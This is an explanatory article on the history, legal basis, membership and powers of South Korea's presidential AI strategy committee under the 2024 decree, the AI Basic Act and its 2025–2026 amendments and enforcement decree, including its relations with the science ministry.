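# South Korea's National AI Committee and its statutory role under the AI Basic Act

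## How the committee began under a presidential decree, 2024 to early 2025

South Korea's National AI Committee sets national policy on artificial intelligence. The president chairs it, and its members include the ministers and outside experts. Yoon Suk Yeol's government created it in 2024, and his successor, Lee Jae Myung, relaunched it on 8 September 2025 as the National AI Strategy Committee, as Asia Business Daily reported in *Presidential National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee Launched*. Its official English name is now the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) uses in its translation of the country's AI law. Here, "the Committee" refers to the body under all three names. Ha Jeong-woo became its full-time vice chair around the start of September 2026, according to Money Today's *Ha Jeong-woo*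 (2026).

The AI Basic Act, formally the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, took effect on 22 January 2026 and gave the Committee a statutory basis. For the sixteen months before that, the Committee's only legal basis was a presidential decree.

### Acts, decrees and resolutions

The Constitution is at the top of South Korea's legal hierarchy, followed by Acts, which the National Assembly, the country's single-chamber parliament, passes. Presidential decrees and the ordinances of the prime minister and the ministries rank below Acts. The executive makes these lower rules without a vote in the Assembly, but they may not contradict an Act, according to the Ministry of Government Legislation.

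An enforcement decree is a presidential decree that supplies the details a particular Act leaves to the government. The Committee began under a different kind of presidential decree, because Korea had no AI Act in the summer of 2024.

Ministries have a firmer legal basis than a committee created by decree. An older English text of the *Government Organization Act*, from the Korea Legislation Research Institute, required that Acts establish each central administrative body and set its duties. One such body is the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which funds AI research, builds computing facilities and is responsible for the AI Basic Act. Asia Business Daily reported that the ministry's 2025 work plan included a national AI computing centre, a seven-year research project on general-purpose AI worth about 1 trillion won, watermarks for AI-generated content, and the detailed rules under the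 new Act.

The Committee had the power to "deliberate and resolve", which means to examine a proposal and decide on it by formal vote, a stronger power than giving advice. Each of its agenda papers begins with a sentence by which the Committee resolves on the attached plan. An older presidential body, the Presidential Advisory Council on Science and Technology (PACST), has separate councils for advising and deliberating. English-language reporting often called the AI Committee simply an advisory body, as did Jie (2025) in *Acting president outlines plan to develop 'Korean ChatGPT'*. The label fits in one respect, because the Committee had no department of its own to carry out its decisions.

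### From an advisory council to a presidential committee

The Committee grew out of a council that was only advisory. On 4 April 2024 MSIT launched the AI Strategy High-Level Council, with 32 members, among them 23 experts from outside government and seven officials. Lee Jong-ho, then science minister, co-chaired it with Yeom Jae-ho, the president of Taejae University. It had six subcommittees and, according to Digital Policy Alert, an attached advisory group of more than 100 companies. According to Smart City Korea's *Government launches 'AI Strategy Highest Level Council'*, the council offered suggestions on talent, chips, research and ethics, which its subcommittees then developed with MSIT and the other ministries. Maeil Business Newspaper reported that MSIT announced 69 AI projects for 2024 at the first meeting, with a combined budget of 710.2 billion won.

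A council chaired by a science minister is poorly placed to settle questions about electricity and land for data centres, or copyright and privacy in AI training, because those matters belong to other ministers of equal rank. That same month, Yoon announced that he would set up a committee directly under himself.

The Cabinet approved the founding decree, the Regulations on the Establishment and Operation of the National AI Committee, on 30 July 2024. Asia Business Daily, in *Steering AI Policy Direction*, reported its terms. The Committee could have up to 45 members, including the president as chair and one vice chair, whom the president would pick from the private members. The president also appointed those private members, for two years at a time. Ten seats went to the heads of government bodies:

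- the ministers of finance, education, science and ICT, foreign affairs, the interior, culture, and trade and industry;
- the chairs of the Korea Communications Commission, the Personal Information Protection Commission and the Digital Platform Government Committee.

The president's senior secretary for science and technology served as the Committee's secretary, and a deputy director of the National Security Office also had a seat. The ministers of defence, health, labour and small business had no seat. The Committee's remit included research and investment strategy, data centres, regulation, ethical principles and the effects of AI on schools, jobs and the economy. A support group of officials and private experts handled the daily work.

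Yoon opened the first meeting on 26 September 2024 at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul, where the Go champion Lee Sedol had played the program AlphaGo eight years earlier. He set a goal of making Korea one of the world's top three AI powers by 2027. Asia Business Daily's *Yoon "Leap to Top 3 AI Powers by 2027"* reports that he thought third place was within reach because experts already counted Korea among six leading countries, with the United States, China, Singapore, France and the United Kingdom.

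Yeom moved from the old council to become vice chair. The Office of the President of the Republic of Korea listed 30 private members and five subcommittees in *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024). The subcommittees covered technology and innovation, industry and the public sector, talent and infrastructure, law and regulation, and safety and trust. Four of the five heads came from universities or a law firm, and the fifth had chaired the Digital Platform Government Committee.

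The first agenda already showed that the science ministry did the drafting. Yeom presented the Committee's vision, but the new science minister, Yoo Sang-im, presented the direction of the national AI strategy. The chief executive of the chipmaker SK Hynix then presented the investment plans of private companies, and a vice minister of trade presented a plan for industry.

According to Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*, the meeting decided to set up a National AI Computing Center by 2030 at a cost of 2 trillion won. It was to increase national computing capacity fifteenfold, to the equivalent of 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Companies had signalled plans to invest 65 trillion won in AI over four years. The government also promised an AI safety institute by November and an AI Basic Act by the end of the year.

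### A new chair and the plan of February 2025

The Committee began work on the full national strategy at a workshop on 2 December 2024 and meant to finish it by the end of March, The Korea Times reported in *Presidential AI committee to devise nat'l AI strategy early next year* (2024). The following night Yoon declared martial law. On 14 December the National Assembly impeached him, which suspended his powers, and an acting president took over his duties, including chairing the Committee. The Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

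Choi Sang-mok, the finance minister and acting president, chaired the Committee's third meeting on 20 February 2025, which about ten officials and 30 private experts attended. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that performed close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. According to Asia Business Daily's *Choi Acting President*, the main agenda item was a plan that the government had first limited to computing infrastructure, then widened in response to DeepSeek to cover models, talent and the use of AI across the economy.

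The agenda paper for that item is the Ministry of Science and ICT's *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* ("Plan to strengthen national AI capability by expanding AI computing infrastructure", 2025). Its cover lists Yoo, the science minister, as the submitter and 20 February as the date of the resolution. Several ministries wrote the attached plan jointly, and it lists who is responsible for each task. The finance, science and trade ministries and the Financial Services Commission shared responsibility for expanding computing infrastructure, while the science ministry alone was responsible for developing models.

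The case for the plan rested on a shortage of GPUs, the processors used to train AI models. All of Korea had 1,961 H100s in 2023, while Meta and Microsoft had about 150,000 each. DeepSeek had reported using only 2,000 H800s, a slower version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with American export limits. The drafters concluded that Korea needed more chips, since even 2,000 was roughly as many as the whole country owned, though DeepSeek's report could also be taken as evidence that a country can manage with few.

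They proposed three stages. First, researchers and companies would make more use of the chips already in a public data centre in Gwangju and in commercial clouds. The government would then add 18,000 GPUs by mid-2026, with 10,000 due by the end of 2025 and the rest going into a new national supercomputer. The computing centre would follow, with 400 billion won in equity and access to 2.5 trillion won in state-backed loans.

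The figure of 10,000 came from a rough calculation. Training a competitive model takes about 2,000 H100s, so ten companies using that many for half a year each would need 10,000 over a year.

The drafters proposed many other measures besides the chips. A contest called World Best LLM would pick a few "national team" developers of large language models and give them GPUs and data. A research programme of about 1 trillion won, some $695 million at the time, would work towards artificial general intelligence. Companies would get tax credits of 30 to 50 percent on AI research and 15 to 35 percent on AI facilities. The drafters also included smaller rule changes, such as allowing data centres in port districts and exempting their server rooms from the rules on how many lifts a building must have.

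Under the resolution, the Committee's subcommittees would also work out the details of the main tasks, and each ministry would report progress to the Committee every six months.

The Ministry of SMEs and Startups used the same procedure at the same meeting, although its minister had no seat under the founding decree. Its *AI 스타트업 육성을 통한 AI 활용 확산방안* (2025), the second item, committed the ministry to raising the number of Korean AI start-ups worth over $1 billion from none to five by 2027. Smart City Korea's *Announcement of 'AI Utilization and Expansion Plan through Fostering AI Startups'* (2025) added a target of raising the share of smaller firms using AI from 28 percent to 50 percent by 2027.

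At the briefing afterwards, a finance ministry official said that Choi had asked for a much faster timetable than first planned. Lee Kyung-woo, the head of the Committee's support group, hoped to hold the World Best LLM contest within three months and said that large corporations could enter. Asia Business Daily covered the briefing in *National AI Team to Develop Korean-Style ChatGPT to Open Applications*.

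Eight weeks later, the ministries published their next steps in the South Korean government's *'국가 AI역량 강화방안' 후속조치* (2025), dated 15 April. Some of the measures had changed between the resolution and the budget.

| Measure | Resolution of 20 February 2025 | Follow-up of 15 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate supply | Wider use of existing public and private GPUs | 1,166 existing GPUs, plus 2,600 leased for 172.3 billion won |
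| 10,000 GPUs by the end of 2025 | About 0.8 trillion won | 1.46 trillion won |
| National supercomputer | 8,000 GPUs in the first half of 2026 | 8,500 GPUs, with Hewlett Packard Enterprise as preferred bidder |
| National AI Computing Center | Joint company in the third quarter of 2025 | Joint company by October 2025, opening by 2027 |
| Korean-made AI chips in the centre | 50 percent by 2030 | Up to 50 percent by 2030 |
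| World Best LLM | A small number of teams | Up to five teams for up to three years, 193.6 billion won |

The estimate for the 10,000 GPUs had nearly doubled. Differences in what the two figures covered may explain part of the increase. The February estimate was for H100s, while the April estimate did not specify a chip model and included servers and the software to run them together. Cloud companies would house the machines, and a state agency under MSIT would own them.

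The April document also shows how much the Committee could not do itself. The tax credits required an amendment to an Act, which an Assembly committee had approved two days before the February meeting and which became law in March. The GPUs required money that was not in the 2025 budget, so the government drew up a supplementary budget with about 1.8 trillion won for AI, to go to the Assembly in late April. This would raise funding for the programmes concerned from 181 billion won to just over 2 trillion. The Committee had got the ministries to back a single list, and its remaining role was to check their progress twice a year.

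### What resting on a decree meant

The president can create a committee by decree, and later reshape or abolish it the same way, without a vote in the National Assembly. Korean governments use this power. In July 2022, two months after Yoon took office, the interior ministry proposed cutting the country's 629 government committees by more than 30 percent, according to Asia Business Daily's *Abolishing the "Plant Committee" That Holds Meetings Only Three Times a Year*. The Presidential Advisory Council on Science and Technology (PACST) is better protected because it is based on Article 127 of the Constitution and its own Act.

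After the change of president, Lee's government replaced the AI Committee on 4 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential Decree No. 35735 establishing National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee*. The new decree took effect on promulgation and repealed the founding one. It ended the terms of all serving members, so the private experts whom Yoon had appointed for two years at the launch left after less than one. It also moved the support group and its budget to the new body. The February 2025 plan kept its standing only because the new decree recognised the old Committee's resolutions as valid.

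An Act would have prevented a president from doing this alone, but it would not necessarily have given the Committee more power over the ministries. The presidential committee on low birth rates, for example, has had a statutory basis, yet critics complained that it could neither make nor carry out policy, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Jeogowi' with Declining Business Continuity to Be Upgraded to Central Administrative Agency*. It had no authority to hire, so it relied on staff lent by the ministries for about a year at a time.

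## What the AI Basic Act of January 2025 gave the committee

The AI Basic Act gave the Committee a legal basis that only the National Assembly can change, and a fixed role in the national AI plan that the government must write every three years. It left most of the work of administering the law to MSIT.

### How 19 bills became one Act

Lawmakers first introduced an AI bill in July 2020, according to the OECD, but the Assembly passed no AI law for more than four years. One obstacle was a clause under which the government would allow new AI products first and regulate them later. Park (2026) writes in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* that MSIT tried to keep the clause and civic groups attacked it. In 2023 the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting the clause, and the bill stalled.

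After a new Assembly began work in mid-2024, its members introduced a fresh set of bills. The law firm Shin & Kim (2024), in *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* ("National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act"), counts 19 bills in the final merger: five from the ruling party, 12 from the opposition and two with sponsors from both sides. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* puts the number at 20. Lawmakers introduced all of them, but MSIT worked closely with the sponsors. Korean ministries can introduce bills themselves, but Park notes that they often leave this to lawmakers because a government bill needs advance public notice and an assessment of its regulatory impact.

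A subcommittee combined the bills in November 2024, and the "allow first" clause was removed during the review. The Assembly's science and ICT committee approved the merged text on 26 November, and the Legislation and Judiciary Committee did so on 17 December. The full Assembly passed it on 26 December, twelve days after impeaching Yoon. Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* describes the support from both sides as overwhelming. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025 and allowed a year for preparation.

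The review subcommittee met only twice on the bill, according to APC, an international network of civil society groups. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reported that several disputes were still open at the Judiciary Committee. Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party objected to the exemption for defence and national security because a presidential decree would define its scope. Kim asked whether the exemption could cover tracking lawmakers' locations, which Kim said had happened during the recent "insurrection". Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party complained that the merged bill gave MSIT an investigative power that was not in the original texts.

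An official from the culture ministry also asked for a duty to disclose which works developers had used to train generative AI. Yoo Sang-im, the science minister, replied that Han Duck-soo, then acting president, had settled the matter that morning. The Committee existed to resolve this kind of dispute between ministries over AI policy, but this one went directly to the acting president.

### The three-year master plan

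Article 6 sets out how the government makes the master plan. According to the OECD summary, the science minister "may" produce one every three years, but Shin & Kim describe this as a duty. So does *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy*, a September 2025 analysis from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington.

MSIT collects the views of relevant ministries and local governments, then drafts the plan. The draft must cover specialist training, AI ethics, investment priorities and the government's response to social changes caused by AI. According to Shin & Kim, the plan's overall purpose is to promote AI technology and industry and make the country more competitive. The plan's stated aim is therefore mainly industrial, though it also covers ethics and social effects.

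The Committee then deliberates and votes on the draft, and MSIT carries out the approved plan. Later changes need another vote unless the enforcement decree lists them as minor.

Ministers already brought their plans to the Committee this way under the 2024 decree. Article 6 made the procedure compulsory for the master plan and set an interval that every administration must follow.

The Committee can vote down a plan it dislikes, but the Act has the ministry draft the plan, which lets it choose most of the options that members see. In practice, however, the rebuilt Committee soon took over and led the work on the first plan itself.

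### Members, functions and internal rules

Under Article 7, the president chairs the Committee and private members must form a majority, as they already did in the 2024 Committee. This requirement probably does less to let the private sector lead AI policy than Shin & Kim suggest, because the president chooses the private members and runs the meetings, and the ministries bring the drafts. It does prevent a future president from filling the Committee mostly with ministers.

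Article 8 lists the Committee's functions. According to ITIF, the Committee decides on the master plan, strategies for research and investment, and which regulations to improve. The founding decree had given it much the same functions, so in substance the Act mostly confirmed its existing remit.

The Committee's one function that applies directly to private companies is setting further safety and reliability requirements for businesses that provide "high-impact AI", as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. MSIT would have to enforce these requirements. High-impact AI means systems that can significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights in certain fields. These include medical devices, nuclear facilities, loan assessments, hiring and the grading of schoolchildren, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment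 of Trust*. Article 34 itself requires these businesses to manage risks, explain the system's results as far as technically possible, protect users, keep humans in charge and document these measures.

Article 9 deals with conflicts of interest. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2025) translates its heading as "Exclusion of, challenge to, and recusal by member". In Korean law, exclusion automatically bars a member from certain cases, a challenge is someone else's request to remove a member from a case, and recusal is the member's own decision to step aside. These rules matter because the committee has a private majority, whose members may work for companies or universities that stand to gain from the plans they vote on.

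Article 10 allows the Committee to set up subcommittees, special committees for particular issues, and groups of expert advisers. The Committee had worked through subcommittees since its launch, so this provision also wrote an existing arrangement into law.

### The force of a recommendation

The Committee can recommend, or give an opinion, that a public body should change a law or system. Article 8 then requires that body, usually a ministry, to draw up a plan for the improvement. Recommendations from advisory councils do not normally carry this obligation.

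The duty is still limited. A ministry has to produce a plan, but it keeps control of the wording and detailed design. If the change requires a new Act, the National Assembly must pass it, and neither the Committee nor the ministry can guarantee that.

The Act also sets no fine for a ministry that fails to respond. The fines MSIT can impose under Article 43 are all for failures by AI businesses. A government agency can count as an AI business when it provides an AI service, but not when it decides policy. The main pressure on a reluctant ministry comes from the Committee's chair, the president, who appoints ministers and can dismiss them. A recommendation is therefore hard for a minister to ignore if the president cares about it, but otherwise the response depends mostly on the ministry's goodwill.

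### What stayed with the ministry

MSIT has the powers that companies are most likely to notice. A business can ask the ministry to confirm whether its system counts as high-impact. Developers of the largest models must send the ministry the results of their safety measures.

Under Article 40, MSIT can investigate when it finds or suspects a breach, or when someone reports one. The power covers the labelling of AI-generated content, the safety duties for the largest models and the duties for high-impact AI. Officials can inspect a company's premises and demand records. If they find a breach, the minister can order the company to "cease or correct the violation", in the official translation that *The Law of Stop* (2026) reproduces.

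In most cases, MSIT can fine a company only after it disobeys an order. A company that fails to label a synthetic video, for example, first receives an order. MSIT can fine a company without a prior order for not telling users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI or, if the company is foreign and above a certain size, for not appointing a representative in Korea. The maximum fine in each case is 30 million won, or about $21,000.

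| Matter | The Committee | MSIT |
|---|---|---|
| Master plan | Deliberates and resolves | Consults, drafts and carries out |
| Changes to laws and systems | Recommends them to the body responsible | Must plan improvements when the recommendation concerns its own field |
| High-impact AI | Can add safety and reliability requirements | Confirms which systems qualify and checks compliance |
| Breaches by companies | No power to punish | Investigates, orders corrections and imposes fines |
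| AI Safety Institute | No direct control | Runs it |

MSIT shares the regulation of AI with other agencies. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* concludes that the country has no single supervisory authority for AI. For instance, the Personal Information Protection Commission still handles personal data, and the Fair Trade Commission handles competition.

The Act also provides for two expert bodies. Article 11 provides for an AI Policy Center to give technical support for the master plan, study the effects of AI on society and the economy, and forecast what new laws the country may need. According to ITIF, a presidential decree settles how the government designates and runs the centre. Article 12 covers the AI Safety Institute, which analyses risks, develops methods for evaluating AI systems and works with similar institutes abroad. The institute had opened in November 2024,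 so the Act again gave a legal basis to a body that already existed. Because the institute belongs to MSIT, the ministry has technical staff for safety questions, while the Committee relies on its members, its advisers and a small support group.

### The argument over a single statute

ITIF's *Regulations Risk AI Framework Act’s Strengths and Global Best Practice Potential* (2025) appeared four months before the Act took effect, while MSIT was still drafting the enforcement decree. Its premise is that strategy, industrial promotion and regulation depend on one another in any country. South Korea was the first to put all three into one law, so success would bring larger gains and mistakes would do more harm. Sejin Kim, who works on Korea for the think tank, warns in the report that "flaws in one policy lever will inevitably weaken the others".

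The think tank approved of the central strategy and most of the support for industry, but found flaws, mainly in the regulatory chapter. It said the definition of an "AI system" was so broad that it could cover ordinary software that makes predictions, and that compulsory labels were technically fragile. It also said the computing power used in training was a poor guide to risk, and that the rules for high-impact AI rewarded paperwork over measurable safety.

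Some of these complaints are persuasive, but they do not show that combining subsidies and duties in one statute is the problem. A company that spends money on labels and records has less to spend on research, whether or not the same Act contains the subsidies. The joint statute would make things worse only if a fault in one chapter affected another because they share a law. Shared definitions could have that effect, but by ITIF's account the term "AI system" matters mainly in Articles 32 to 35, which are all regulatory. The remedies ITIF proposes are amendments to individual articles, which the Assembly can pass without reopening the rest of the Act.

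The argument is more convincing about Article 8, which does give one body a role in both strategy and regulation. ITIF warned that the power to recommend legal changes made the Committee a "de facto master regulator". It argued that a central committee cannot understand medical AI as well as the health ministry does, or self-driving cars as well as the transport ministry does. It therefore wanted the Committee to keep the master plan and the allocation of resources but lose its power over rules.

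The label goes too far, because a ministry that receives a recommendation writes its own plan in response, and the sector regulators keep their powers. The Act also gives way to other laws that contain special provisions, as Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party told the Judiciary Committee. Still, a president who wanted a particular rule could use the National AI Committee to push a ministry towards it, and ITIF is right that general expertise might then override specialist knowledge.

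Park's history of the Act raises a different concern about combining promotion and regulation in one law. MSIT wanted a law quickly, so it combined the two to give each side something to vote for, a practice known as logrolling. Officials suggested informally that the main aim was to support industry and that regulation was included to win votes from progressive lawmakers. Park adds that the ministry's AI policy office grew out of a telecommunications regulator, and that a law covering every industry expanded its authority. In Park's view, the rush led to mistakes in the text, including overlapping rules on synthetic content.

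Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, advised the ministry in 2021 against following the European model and holds a position at the Committee. Park's account of the ministry's motives therefore comes from a participant with a stake in the dispute. The evidence for a bargain is still good, because the earlier bill had stalled over a clause that favoured industry.

That bargain is also the best practical case for a single statute. A law that only promoted AI would have needed votes from some of the lawmakers who wanted safeguards, while MSIT would have had little interest in one that only regulated it. The combined law passed with support from both parties, and the Committee got its statutory basis as part of the deal. A single statute also has an administrative advantage, because investment and ethics belong to the same master plan. The Committee has to consider them together,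 and a ministry cannot present a spending programme as if someone else were responsible for its social effects.

Other critics, unlike ITIF, feared that regulation would be too weak. A contributor to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argued in September 2025 that the draft enforcement decree favoured industry so heavily that regulation became largely symbolic. The Korean digital rights group Jinbonet (2025) criticised weak penalties and poor remedies for people harmed by AI systems. In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, an article on the Act and social security, Yang (2025) describes the Act as combining the European emphasis on rights with the American emphasis on industry, with more weight on industry.

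The small fines support these critics, since 30 million won is trivial for a large technology company. But compliance can cost far more than a fine, especially for a small company that has to document a high-impact system. A more basic conflict is that MSIT is responsible for both promoting the AI industry and regulating it. Splitting the Act in two would not remove this conflict if MSIT administered both laws.

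On 31 December 2025, three weeks before the Act took effect, the National Assembly passed an amendment that changed the Committee's name and membership, among other provisions, but kept the basic structure. The amendment showed that the Assembly could correct mistakes in the Act without replacing it.

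## The rebuilt committee and the enforcement decree, 2025 to 2026

In September 2025, President Lee Jae Myung replaced the Committee described in Article 7 with a body that had a new name, more members and wider duties. The Assembly therefore had to amend the Act before it took effect.

During the 2025 election campaign, Lee promised to strengthen the Committee and lead AI policy personally, according to a 5 September bulletin from the law firm Shin & Kim. A decree was the quickest way to strengthen it because it needed only the Cabinet's approval. The Cabinet approved the decree on 2 September, and it took effect two days later. In theory the Committee was a new body, but in effect it replaced Yoon's, as the regulatory news service MLex noted in *South Korea approves creation of reorganized, strengthened AI committee* (2025).

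### What the September decree changed

| | Founding decree, 2024 | Decree of 4 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 45 | 50 |
| Vice chairs | One | Three |
| Private vice chair | Not full-time | Full-time |
| Ministers | Seven, including finance, science and trade | Adds defence, health, environment, labour and small business |
| Chief AI Officer council | None | Vice ministers and deputy mayors |

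The new members included the labour and small business ministers, who could now vote on the plans their own officials would have to carry out.

Lim Moon-young, chief executive of the firm Future Transition, took the full-time post and charge of the Committee's practical operations. A president has little time to run a committee, so this appointment probably mattered more to its daily work than the five extra seats.

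The decree also added three matters on which the Committee could deliberate and resolve:

- the national vision for AI and the long-term strategy;
- the coordination of AI policies and programmes between ministries;
- checks on whether ministries carry out those policies and programmes, and with what results.

The old Committee already decided on plans by formal vote, so Shin & Kim understated its role in expecting these powers to turn a mainly advisory body into one that makes strategy and sees it through. The larger change was in what happened after a vote. In February 2025 the ministries' duty to report every six months came from one resolution and covered only one plan, whereas checking on ministries was now a permanent function. The power to coordinate also gave the Committee a clear reason to step into disputes like the one over copyright in December 2024.

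MLex's *South Korea enacts regulation on reorganized national AI strategy committee* (2025) presents the decree as a deliberate move from Yoon's industry-centred model to a broader strategy that includes security and governance. The seats for defence, health and labour support that reading, but the 2024 remit already covered ethics and social effects, and the rebuilt Committee's first agenda was largely industrial.

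### The Chief AI Officer council

Under the decree, each ministry on the Committee has a chief AI officer, usually its vice minister. Local governments have them too, at deputy mayor level. These officials form the Chief AI Officer council, which helps draw up AI policies and move programmes forward. After ministers agree on the outline of a plan at a plenary meeting, each ministry has to find the staff and money for it, and the council gives the Committee a named person in each ministry to ask about this.

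The president picks the council's chair from among the Committee's members. According to the Action Plan, whose draft the council discussed in autumn 2025, the chair is in practice the president's senior secretary for AI. This lets the presidential office reach every vice minister involved without going through MSIT or the Committee's vice chair.

### The launch and the first tasks

The Committee held its launch and first plenary meeting on 8 September 2025 at Seoul Square. It had 34 private experts across eight subcommittees, up from 30 experts and five subcommittees in 2024. Members heard how the government would prepare the Action Plan, which it wanted to finish by November.

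The Committee also approved a new round of bidding for the National AI Computing Center, which still needed a private partner, Choonsik Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea launches reorganized AI committee to speed up sector's development*. To attract bidders, the government raised the limit on private ownership from 49 percent to more than 70 percent, according to Asia Business Daily. It also dropped the requirement that half the centre's AI chips be Korean-made, a goal of the February plan. The centre was now to have 15,000 GPUs by 2028 and 50,000 by 2030. The old Committee's plan therefore remained legally valid, but the new Committee changed it without difficulty.

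On 26 September 2025 a fire broke out at the Daejeon centre of the National Information Resources Service, which houses computer systems for the whole government. Workers were moving lithium-ion batteries to the basement, away from the servers, when one of the batteries sparked. All 709 systems in the centre stopped, and restoring them took 95 days. On 28 September Lee ordered the Committee to redesign the state's information systems from scratch and report back. The Committee recounts these events in *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스·혁신 추진방향* ("Direction for the governance and innovation of AI government infrastructure", 2026), the paper it produced five months later.

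The order shows that a president can extend the Committee's role well beyond AI strategy. The server room fire had little to do with AI strategy, but the repair involved many ministries, and Lee could use the Committee to coordinate them. The ministries still had to do the work. By May 2026 the interior ministry, with MSIT and the National Intelligence Service, had set out how to move government systems to cloud computing, and it intended to finish the detailed plan by the end of the year.

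### How the amendment brought the Act into line

The September decree rebuilt the Committee but could not amend the Act. On 22 January 2026 the Act was due to give a legal basis to a "National Artificial Intelligence Committee" with much the same functions as in 2024, while the body actually operating was the National AI Strategy Committee. The Act would have prevailed wherever the two versions conflicted, and the three new powers would have had no legal basis except the decree.

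The Assembly passed the amendment on 30 December 2025 and the government promulgated it on 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect. The changes to the Committee took effect on the same day as the Act, so the original Article 7 never applied. According to a Shin & Kim bulletin on new legislation (2026), the stated purpose of renaming the Committee was to expand its capacity and functions.

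The Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation of the amended Act shows the change in the headings of the relevant articles:

| Article | Heading in January 2025 | Heading in January 2026 | Effect for the Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Formulation of master plans for artificial intelligence | Formulation of AI master plans | The renamed body votes on the master plan |
| 7 | National Artificial Intelligence Committee | Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy | The rebuilt body has a statutory basis |
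| 8 | Functions of the Committee | Functions of the Council | Its functions are wider |
| 9 | Exclusion of, challenge to, and recusal by member | Same | Rules on conflicts of interest remain |
| 10 | Sectoral committees | Expert standing committees | It can still work through smaller groups |

The translators probably chose some of the new wording themselves. For example, they shortened "artificial intelligence" to "AI" in many headings, and the new English name for the groups under Article 10 may not reflect a change in how those groups work.

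Most of the amendment concerned other matters, including training data, AI research institutes and help for people who have trouble using AI. *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the amendment left the disputed rules for companies and the fines unchanged. That made it easier to pass, because the parties could agree on the shape of a committee and on more support for industry without reopening the argument over regulation.

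Once the Act was in force, the September decree was largely redundant, because the Committee now existed under Article 7 and the Act's own enforcement decree governed its composition and operation. It is less clear whether the government also formally repealed the September decree. Under the Act, the president can still adjust the details by decree, but can no longer use a decree to abolish the Committee or remove its statutory functions.

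### The enforcement decree

MSIT drafted the enforcement decree. It explained its approach to the Committee at the meeting on 8 September 2025 and asked government bodies for their views. On 17 September it published early drafts of the decree, two ministerial notices and five sets of guidelines. The Committee had approved a plan to finish these rules by early October, but the formal comment period on the decree ran from 12 November to 22 December. The National Information Society Agency accepted comments through its website until 21 January 2026, the day before the decree took effect.

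The Assembly passed the amendment eight days after the formal comment period closed, so people commented on the draft while the Act still provided for the old committee.

The decree's statement of purpose lists the composition and operation of the National AI Strategy Committee first. On the master plan, the Act leaves one important question to the decree: which changes are minor enough to skip a Committee vote. The more changes the decree counted as minor, the more MSIT could revise the plan without returning to the Committee. The decree also covers how the government designates the AI Policy Center.

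Most of the detail concerns work that MSIT does itself. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press release on the draft, sets out the main points:

- When a company asks whether its system counts as high-impact AI, MSIT normally has 30 days to answer and can extend this once by another 30.
- MSIT can add exceptions to the labelling rules by issuing a notice, which does not require a new decree.
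- The safety duties for the largest models start at 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training, ten times the EU's threshold and the same as California's.
- MSIT settles the criteria for high-impact AI with the ministry responsible for each field.

The ministry said it had put promotion ahead of regulation and kept requirements to a minimum. It also accepted that a company that meets similar duties under another law, such as the one on digital medical products, has met the corresponding duties under the AI Basic Act. This partly addresses the concern that a general AI law would override specialist regulators. According to Shin & Kim, for at least the first year MSIT is imposing no fines and investigating only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations.

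On 21 May 2026 MSIT proposed an amendment to the decree, with comments open until 19 June. The amendment was to take effect on 21 July, together with the parts of the amended Act that needed more detailed rules. None of the main changes that Shin & Kim describes concerns the Committee, whose reorganisation had already taken effect in January.

The proposal widened the definition of people at a disadvantage in using AI. Besides disabled people and those over 65, it now included job seekers, farmers, women returning to work after a career break and employees of small firms outside the Seoul area. These groups, along with students at universities outside the capital region and people in science and engineering, could receive help with the cost of AI services. The proposal also set out how universities and companies could open AI research institutes with MSIT's permission.

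The amended Act also tells public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy goods and services. An industry association would confirm which products qualify, and MSIT could add others by notice. Officials are not liable for losses from buying an AI product unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence, according to Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared*. Both versions of the decree thus gave MSIT more administrative work and more influence over AI policy, through small decisions that the Committee never votes on.

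### Doubts about the "control tower"

When the September decree took effect, MSIT said the decree gave the Committee the institutional basis to be the "control tower" for AI, a term in Korean politics for a body that directs the rest of the government on an issue. In the same statement, MSIT described itself as the dedicated ministry with the expertise in AI policy.

Others have since claimed the role of AI control tower. On 30 August 2026 Lee Hae-min, the president's new senior secretary for AI, promised to act as a control tower for the national AI strategy, iNews24 reported. The next day Ha Jeong-woo, on taking office as the Committee's full-time vice chair, called the Committee the country's highest control tower for AI policy, according to Ahn Se-jun (2026) in *하정우 국가AI전략위 부위원장* ("Ha Jeong-woo, vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee").

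In *李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다* ("The gap in the Lee government's AI team is over"), Jang Yu-mi (2026) writes that the presidential office coordinates the ministries, the Committee sets medium- and long-term strategy, and MSIT carries out policy. This division is more believable than a single control tower. Under it, the president's staff do much of the coordinating that the September decree assigned to the Committee, which fits the senior secretary's role as chair of the Chief AI Officer council.

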